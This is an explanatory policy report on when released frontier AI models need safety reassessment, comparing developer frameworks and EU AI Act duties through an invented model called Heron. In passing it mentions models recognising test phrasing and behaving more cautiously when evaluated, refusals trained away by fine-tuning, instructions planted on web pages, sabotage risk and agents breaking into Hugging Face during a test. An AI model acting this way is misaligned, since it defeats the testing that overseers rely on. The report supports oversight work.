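# When a Released Frontier AI Model Should Be Reassessed

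## What does a safety assessment cover, and what can change after release?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can write working software and explain laboratory science might also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. Developers therefore test a model for dangerous capabilities to decide whether to release it and with what protections. The product keeps changing after release. The developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools or lets it compute for longer on hard questions. Customers adapt it to their own work, and outsiders find uses that the testers missed. Reassessment means repeating some or all of the testing after release, but it is difficult to tell which changes call for it.

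### What a full assessment contains

A full assessment includes all the dangerous-capability tests, safeguard tests and risk judgement used to decide whether to release a model. Many developers describe theirs in a published safety policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), these policies most often cover the dangers of help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

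Capability tests vary widely in cost. The cheapest are question sets that a computer can mark. Others test whether the model can complete a whole task, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable machine. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how far each group gets. Red-teamers act as attackers and search by hand for whatever the fixed tests miss.

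Scores on all of these depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training and software that lets the model work in many steps. Without it, a model with dangerous capabilities may look harmless. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the European Union, sets two minimum standards. Testers should match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they should test it with the kind of tools and software it will have in real use. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to July 2025 and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

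Testers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model and while the model is still being developed for a Critical one.

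Testers cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a model has reached a threshold, so they use proxy tests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company considers the scores together with expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. The judgement can also begin from partial evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI assigned it that level on 1 September.

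Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model. They include trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and limits on access. Testers try to defeat them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, or by training the model further to see whether it still refuses. Samwald and colleagues tie the depth of this testing to how much the risk judgement depends on the safeguards working.

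At OpenAI, for example, an internal group of leaders then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is the process in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, or model card, which describes the tests, risks and safeguards.

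Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most kinds of evaluation, which is a long time for a company that ships an update every few weeks. The developer can therefore start with a light test, an inexpensive and mostly automated set of tests used to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges the developer to run either a light test or a full assessment.

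### A conclusion with conditions attached

After a full assessment, the developer judges roughly that, on present knowledge, this version of the model poses an acceptable risk when it is used by a specific group of people with specific tools, safeguards and computation per answer. That is a narrower conclusion than "the model is safe". Each of these conditions can change after release, as can the model itself and what is known about its risks.

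Developers accept this, at least in writing. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to write down the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and OpenAI says it does so. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that someone bypasses. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

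Which conditions matter most depends on the argument behind the conclusion. Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI could argue that its models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in the fields it tracked. By July 2026, that argument applied to only some of those fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relies on safeguards fitted to each model to justify their release in those fields. None of the three reaches High in AI self-improvement, so the older argument still applies there. That argument fails when a model becomes more capable, but an argument based on safeguards can fail without any gain in capability, if the model's refusals become less reliable or someone publishes a way to bypass the classifier.

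The reference version is the last version of a model that received a full assessment, and it is the baseline for judging later versions. A material change is one large enough to undermine the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. This doesn't depend on how much engineering the change took, so a single new setting may be a material change.

### What can change

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Most of a model's knowledge comes from a large initial training run. The developer then adjusts the weights in post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Post-training includes fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of the resulting model. Many customers instead access the model through an alias, a name that the developer can point to a new snapshot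 without any change to the customer's software. Published scores can also change between snapshots. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

A released model's weights do not change between updates. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the current cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up in stored text, which the operator can delete, and its weights are unchanged. The essay's main concern is continual learning, in which the weights would update during use and evaluators would have no fixed model to test, though this had not reached frontier models at scale when the essay appeared. It argues that an evaluation of today's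 models stays valid until the next discrete update. That claim is too strong if "update" means new weights, because much around the weights can change while they stay frozen.

The system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can change after release. So can the inference settings, which govern how the model produces an answer. The most important of these for risk is inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. OpenAI's preview card shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort. A single score would not show how much the result depends on that setting.

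Tools let a model do more than produce text. Browsing the web, running code and controlling a computer are affordances, meaning things the model's surroundings let it do. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. A scaffold that testers build for their own use is usually called a harness. Developers supply some scaffolds, but customers and hobbyists write many more.

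Fine-tuning access lets customers change a hosted model's weights by training it on their own examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, they supply a scoring rule, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

A developer may also change the safeguards, for example by loosening a classifier that blocks too many innocent questions or dropping an access limit. The number of users matters because a misuse that occurs once in ten million conversations happens ten times as often when traffic grows tenfold. The kind of user matters too, because opening a model to the public after a trial with vetted firms brings in people whom the original assessment did not have to cover.

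What outsiders know about a model can change while the product stays the same. A researcher publishes a jailbreak, a hobbyist finds a prompting method that doubles the score on a hard test, or an accident reveals an unexpected behaviour. The risk already existed at release, but the estimate of it was wrong. A developer can schedule its next snapshot but not other people's discoveries, so reassessment triggers tied to the developer's own actions will miss some of what matters.

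### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

These changes affect a model's capability, behaviour or safeguards, and a test of one may reveal nothing about the others. Capability is what the model can do when a competent person tries hard to get results from it. Behaviour is what it tends to do in ordinary use, such as misleading a user or going beyond its instructions. Policy documents often call this "propensity". Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent the model's capabilities from causing harm.

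The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay uses an imagined coding assistant that learns during use to show the difference between a change in capability and a change in safeguards. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities, so the assistant learns more about how to exploit those vulnerabilities, which is a change in capability. Other users push back when it refuses, most of them for legitimate reasons, and it gradually learns to refuse less. This weakens its safeguards, even if its knowledge stays the same. The essay is about continual learning, but an ordinary training update could have either effect.

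Repeating the capability tests would catch the growth in knowledge but would probably miss the loss of refusals, because testers deliberately remove refusals for these tests. OpenAI's policy, as excerpted by METR, calls for testing a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals, since a refusal could be mistaken for inability. To find out whether the refusals still work, testers have to try to bypass them in the product as customers receive it.

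Assessing a model's behaviour requires a third method, which is to observe it in realistic situations where nobody has asked it to misbehave. These tests are fragile because a model may learn to recognise the formal phrasing of an evaluation and act more cautiously there than elsewhere. The result would then tell us little about how the model behaves outside tests.

In practice the categories overlap. A trained refusal is both a safeguard and a behaviour, and it depends on the same weights as the model's skills. Training meant only to improve programming can therefore change how the model refuses, so new weights put more of an assessment in doubt than a new classifier does.

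### Why "the same model" is ambiguous

A rule requiring a new assessment for every new model would be difficult to apply because the word "model" has no settled meaning. In the glossary of the EU code, Samwald and colleagues allow for one model to have many versions, which may be fine-tuned for different purposes or have different tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In comparisons between models, it refers to a single version.

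The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat a model as the same model from the start of its large initial training run through everything the developer later does to it, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. The legal benefit is that a developer's duties continue through every update. But two products with different weights, tools and safeguards can then be "the same model" in law even when an assessment of one is little guide to the safety of the other. The relevant comparison for safety is with the reference version, on the particular points that its assessment relied on.

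### An invented example, January to June

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron in January after a full assessment. Heron solves 9 of 40 realistic break-in tasks in cybersecurity. The developer treats a score of 20 as a sign that a model has reached the capability threshold, so it releases Heron without special cyber safeguards. Heron is over the biology threshold, but the developer accepts the risk because Heron refuses dangerous requests and a classifier screens questions and answers. Red-teamers tried for three weeks to get past these combined safeguards and failed. In 1,000 simulated office tasks, Heron went beyond its instructions twice. It has no web access, one reasoning mode and no fine-tuning service.

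In March the alias moves to a new snapshot with better programming skills. The weights are different, so the score of 9 out of 40, the two lapses in 1,000 and the reliability of the refusals now describe an older version. Only the classifier, a separate program, is unchanged. The developer may well believe that the difference is small, and could check with a light test, starting with the 40 tasks.

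Heron gains web browsing in April. It scored 9 without being able to look anything up, and it can now read current reports of software flaws. Attackers can also now reach Heron by planting instructions on web pages it reads. The classifier screens what users type, the red-teamers never tried this kind of attack, and the 1,000 office tasks did not include the open web.

In May the developer adds a mode in which Heron reasons for much longer. This affects the cyber result most, because Heron was tested at the only setting available in January, and that result doesn't show how it performs with more reasoning. The biology result is less affected, because it never depended on Heron lacking the knowledge and the classifier still screens every answer.

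Fine-tuning access, added in June, may let customers train the refusals away. That would leave only the classifier, whereas the red-teamers had tested the two safeguards together. A customer with a scoring rule for break-in tasks could also train Heron to improve its cyber skills, and the January tests included no such training.

If customers can accept or decline each of the four changes, Heron has sixteen possible configurations by June (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and the January assessment covered one of them. Testing each change separately on the January version would cover four more. This would still miss the configuration a capable attacker would pick, which combines the new snapshot, web browsing, full-length reasoning and a round of the attacker's own training.

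## Which changes do developers' own policies treat as reasons to reassess?

Developers cannot repeat a full assessment every time they change a model, so their safety policies contain rules for when to repeat it. The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published in 2023 and 2024, called for new tests after computation grew by a set amount, and in some cases also set a limit in months. Most of the rules that replaced these call for reassessment when the developer judges a change to be "material" or "significant".

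### Early rules based on computation and time

The early rules measured growth in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its training methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. A developer can estimate this figure before testing the new model, so it can plan the next round of tests.

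Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between rounds of evaluation. Because each result had to hold until the next round, the policy also called for a buffer, meaning that the tests should show that a model would stay below the capability threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, after using the extra time to improve elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer because Anthropic had no method that could predict it with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it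 extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the policy's change log, the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods.

The revised rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a light test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged from automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements. If neither condition applied, the policy required no further testing, though a designated officer could still order a full assessment.

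The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so a model could become due for reassessment even if its weights hadn't changed. Anthropic dropped both numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### Newer rules based on judgement

Within seven months, Google narrowed its rule for reassessing later versions of a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a further risk assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, because such a change might alter the risk or undermine the grounds for accepting it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, turns this reason into a second condition. Google now has to reassess a later version only if the version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the risk.

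To apply this rule, Google checks new versions when a post-training run ends and compares them with the last fully assessed version. It considers the model's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. It may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the threshold.

The second condition avoids unnecessary work, since a model far below every threshold can become much better at translation without becoming dangerous. But both conditions require a gain in capability, so an update that only weakened a model's refusals would not meet them. A separate provision partly fills this gap for models that have reached a threshold, because Google may revise its judgement of their remaining risk in response to monitoring and incidents after release.

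Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report analyses the risks of all its publicly available models together with the safeguards around them. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks, which do not include cyberattacks, are chemical and biological weapons, automated research and high-stakes misalignment, in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets commits sabotage. Anthropic has a similar duty within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed.

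The old numerical rule determined when Anthropic had to test a model, whereas the new one determines when it has to publish an analysis. The policy does not define "significantly", and it does not require a separate analysis when safeguards change. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. The public might therefore not learn about a loosened classifier until months later.

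OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a different kind of test. Google and Anthropic compare a new version with an older one, while OpenAI considers whether a release might reach a capability threshold. The framework covers any new or updated release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. OpenAI gives several examples:

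- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones used only inside the company;
- significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

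The Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards, settles unclear cases.

The example of incremental updates is circular. OpenAI cannot know that an update brought an unexpected gain until it tests the update, but the framework requires its standard automated tests only for releases that are already covered. The framework also emphasizes thresholds, which are far apart. An update to GPT-5.6, which already has safeguards for the High level in cybersecurity, could be much better at hacking and still fall short of Critical. The framework would then cover the update only if OpenAI considered the gain unexpectedly large or the old safeguards report out of date.

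These rules come from the April 2025 version and may change. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, has broader triggers. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risk. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable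 model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The exception for a coming release makes sense when the new model will replace the old one. But the old model may stay in use, and a company that releases a more capable model every month could rely on the exception repeatedly. OpenAI would still have to respond if it had grounds to think the old model's risk was no longer acceptable, but it is less committed to looking for such grounds. The framework says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run light tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

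Of these companies, Meta gives the most detailed list of product changes. Under the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a preparedness report, containing its risk assessment and test results, for each frontier model trained from scratch. A significant update also needs a report if it involves substantially more computation than the last version that had one, or if the model has crossed a risk threshold. So does a significant change that materially increases dangerous capabilities. Meta's examples include tools for running code, agent scaffolds and new kinds of input or output, such as speech or robot control. Meta also promises to update a report promptly after a major incident, or when it gives a model more affordances, for example by releasing the weights of a previously closed model.

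Meta presumes that a model with smaller modifications keeps its old risk rating, even if the modifications increase dangerous capabilities, as long as they are not "material". It is stricter about trials on a small percentage of its users, and carries out a preliminary assessment first if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous fields than earlier ones. Google may skip its assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

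### How the policies compare

In the table, "named" means a company lists the change as a reason to check, reassess or update its analysis. "Implied" means broader wording could cover the change, and "absent" means neither applies.

| Change | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
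| New weights | Named: check after post-training | Implied: "significantly more capable" model | Named: updates with unexpectedly large gains | Named: further post-training | Named: significant updates |
| More inference compute | Implied: better performance | Absent | Implied: changed conditions of release | Implied: changed risk profile | Implied: changes that raise capability |
| New tools | Implied: new capabilities | Absent | Implied: significant new features | Named: integrations | Named: tools and scaffolds |
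| Fine-tuning access | Absent | Absent | Named | Implied: changed use | Implied: more affordances |
| Outside evidence | Named: monitoring and incidents | Implied: new information in the next Risk Report | Named: signs that safeguards are failing | Named: serious incidents | Named: major incidents |
| Elapsed time | Absent | Named: every 3 to 6 months | Implied: periodic in-depth tests, no interval | Named: decision every 6 months, with exceptions | Implied: periodic review of safeguards, no interval |

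None of the companies names an increase in inference compute as a trigger for reassessment. OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, and Google tries to use an appropriate amount of inference compute in its tests. These approaches work for settings that exist at the time of the assessment, but they would not have helped with Heron, the invented model whose developer added a longer reasoning mode four months after release.

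Only the Preparedness Framework lists fine-tuning access as a reason to reassess. Meta partly accounts for this before release. If it might offer a fine-tuning service for a model, it trains the model on dangerous skills to estimate how capable customers could make it. This covers a service planned from the start, but adding one later would trigger reassessment only if Meta regarded it as an additional affordance or a material change.

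Anthropic's missing entries are less serious than they look because its next Risk Report must cover every publicly available model, whatever has changed around it. A new tool or setting should therefore receive some attention within about six months, though customers may have been using it for most of that time.

The outcome also depends on which older version a company uses for comparison. Suppose that successive snapshots of Heron solve 12, 15 and 18 of the 40 break-in tasks, up from 9 at the full assessment. Each snapshot solves three more tasks than the one before, but the last solves twice as many as the reference version and is two short of the warning level of 20. Google compares new versions with the reference version, so it should notice the doubling. Anthropic compares a new model with any whose risks it has analysed in a public document, including a system card. If every snapshot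 came with a short public analysis, the baseline would rise with each release and perhaps no snapshot would ever count as significantly more capable, although the public could still read the analyses.

### Fixed triggers or judgement?

Fixed triggers are easy to plan for and easy to check. Anthropic could report a three-day delay in 2024 because its policy contained a deadline. A comparable lapse would be much harder to establish under the present rule for "significantly more capable" models, since reasonable people could disagree about which models qualify. A fixed trigger also applies during a busy launch, when a company may be most tempted to decide that a change is minor.

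The main argument against the early triggers is that computation and time are poor measures of risk. In 2025 OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A model might therefore gain dangerous skills well before its effective compute had grown fourfold, and giving it a web browser requires no training at all. The triggers can also require a full assessment when little has changed. Anthropic's experience with the three-month cycle suggests that this can harm safety as well as slow the business, because rushing weakens elicitation.

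These are good reasons not to rely on computation and time alone, but they don't show that a policy would be better without numerical triggers. Anthropic first responded to rushed testing by lengthening the interval, and it kept numerical triggers for another sixteen months. During that period, the responsible officer could order an assessment that the triggers did not require, but the rule gave the officer no power to waive one that they did. By contrast, the exceptions in OpenAI's six-monthly review let the company use its judgement to skip an update that is due.

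Numerical thresholds can also be based on what a model can do. Meta's cybersecurity tests start with simple hacking challenges and allow the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and holds back the planned release until it has tested the model on more realistic attacks. Meta must produce further evidence before it can conclude that the risk is lower. An outsider with similar challenges could roughly check the result.

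But a fixed test goes out of date. Once most frontier models can solve the simple challenges, the test no longer distinguishes small changes from large ones, and the developer has to choose a harder test and a new pass mark. Anthropic gave a related reason for abandoning prespecified evaluations in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A developer could also stay below the threshold by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

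A company that uses judgement to decide when to reassess a model can respond to changes that nobody thought to list, and can concentrate its testing where the risk is greatest. However, these judgements have become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Applying that trigger still requires judgement, but comparing a model with a named predecessor is easier than deciding whether it could replace a researcher.

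A more basic objection is that the company deciding whether a change is significant also wants to release it, and finding it significant means extra work and perhaps delay. Companies have some safeguards against this conflict of interest. OpenAI sends unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, although the group's members are OpenAI leaders. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, such as whether a Risk Report appeared on time, not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Outside experts must review the reasoning in a Risk Report only if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests a review.

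These protections work best once a company has produced an analysis for others to criticise. If it decides a change is too small to need one, outsiders may have nothing to examine, because none of the rules on later versions requires the company to publish that decision and its reasons. Anthropic's schedule limits how long such a decision can go unexamined, since Anthropic must include the model in its next Risk Report even if it never considered the model significantly more capable. Google and Meta set no comparable deadline for their released models.

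## What does the law require when a released model is changed?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its numerical triggers, so it matters what the law requires regardless of that policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risk for as long as a model is in use, and a voluntary code sets out when they should test again. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a model, but leaves the largest developers to decide what that phrase means.

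### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The EU duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for models so capable that their risks could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market, called the provider, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

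A model can enter this group after release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects providers of smaller models to keep counting training computation throughout a model's life, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total passes the threshold. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

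The Act states the duty to assess risk in general terms, and the code supplies the detail about updates. The Commission calls following the code a straightforward way for a company to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though Samwald and colleagues note that it is not conclusive evidence. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep to the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must still assess its models throughout their lives and explain how it does so, for example by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

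These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but according to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a provider to add safeguards or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025, the code's chairs worried that the office had too few staff for this work. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, they supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and asked for continuing guidance on how to comply.

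Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, this later deadline covers a model's whole lifecycle, and a provider's own updates count as part of the same model. The later deadline would therefore seem to apply to an update released in late 2026 to a model from early 2025, even if the update made the model much more capable.

### When the code calls for new tests

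The code has separate rules for light tests and full assessments. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

The code sets no numbers for these triggers. Each company chooses its own, then describes and justifies them in a safety framework that it must give to the AI Office unredacted. One company could test every month and another each time it doubles the computation available per answer. The office can question a weak choice, but the public may see only a summary of the framework.

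Between trigger points, signatories also monitor how people use the model and follow up on serious incidents. If the light tests or this other evidence raise concerns, they widen or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one.

The rule for full assessments depends on the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office when it releases a model. The report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report, and carry out the full assessment behind it, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

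- One of the conditions that the company had said would invalidate its justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
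- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have greatly improved.

This covers an update that only weakens a model's refusals, which Google's rule for later versions does not cover. The code also mentions inference compute in Measures 1.2 and 7.6, but none of the company policies compared in the previous section lists it as a trigger for reassessment.

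But the word "materially" leaves room for judgement. A new tool does not automatically trigger a full assessment. The company must first decide whether the tool changes the model enough to weaken the reasons for accepting its risk. The conflict of interest described in the previous section therefore remains, although a regulator can now ask to see the evidence.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that meets the test, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. If an outsider finds a better prompting method, the company has a "reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define. In either case, the company can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply. For example, Heron's developer would not have to repeat a biology study that a new cyber tool did not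 affect.

The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it promptly sends an interim report that includes its reasons for accepting the risk. A changed model might therefore be in use for some weeks before the office sees the full results.

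There is also a time limit for changes that nobody considered significant. Every six months, signatories must update the reports on their most capable released models, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed model for every risk the company has identified.

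The no-change exception is stricter than the version in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which waives an update if capabilities have not *materially* changed. Under the code's wording, several small improvements or one new tool would rule out the exception. Even when one of the three exceptions applies, a company must update its report if a change has undermined the report's justification.

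Each Model Report must also tell the AI Office, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The office could compare that plan with the updates that follow.

### The shortcut for similar models

Many updates make little difference to risk, and Appendix 2 of the code lets companies do less work for them. The company first chooses a "safe reference model" to compare the updated model with. This is usually a model that has passed a full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, but a model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify. The company must know enough about the reference model to make a proper comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

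A new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

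The code normally requires testing by independent outside evaluators, but a model that qualifies is exempt. The company also need not give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can skip the six-monthly update as well. The company must still assess the model itself and send a report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable one or do the work it skipped.

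This arrangement is sensible for a snapshot that translates better but is otherwise much the same. It is less reliable for changes in safeguards, because lightweight benchmarks mostly measure capability and the remaining condition covers only *known* differences. A company that hadn't tested whether an update weakened the model's refusals might not know of any difference.

The baseline could also rise with each release, as it could under Anthropic's rule. The code does not clearly prevent a model that used the shortcut from becoming the reference model for the next version, so the latest version might be far more capable than the one outside evaluators tested.

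### When another company changes the model

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, interprets the guidelines to mean that a developer's own updates never create a new model in law. The legal position is less clear when a customer or another company makes the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who must then comply.

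Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵.

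Outsiders often don't know how much computation went into a model. If they cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, a company that didn't know the original figure would face one-sixth of the limit that applies to a company that did.

The Commission uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says the rule is meant for a time when companies use more computation to adapt models.

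For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

Training away a model's refusals can take far less than a third of the original computation. Since the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change had significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The original developer also has some responsibility for smaller changes. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that it should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Under the code, developers are accordingly expected to use safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

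With a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear which company is modifying the model. The customer chooses the training examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. That would favor treating Heron's developer as the modifier, at least while the customized versions stay on its servers.

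### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another way to decide whether a modified model is new would be to measure how much its behavior has changed. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of this idea. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it covers when a model becomes legally distinct rather than when its safety needs reassessment. But both questions require a way to measure how much a model differs from an earlier version.

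The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. The definition covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the product's legal compliance or intended purpose. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, concluded that the definition does not transfer directly to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) makes the milder claim that the purpose of such models and of AI agents is harder to discern.

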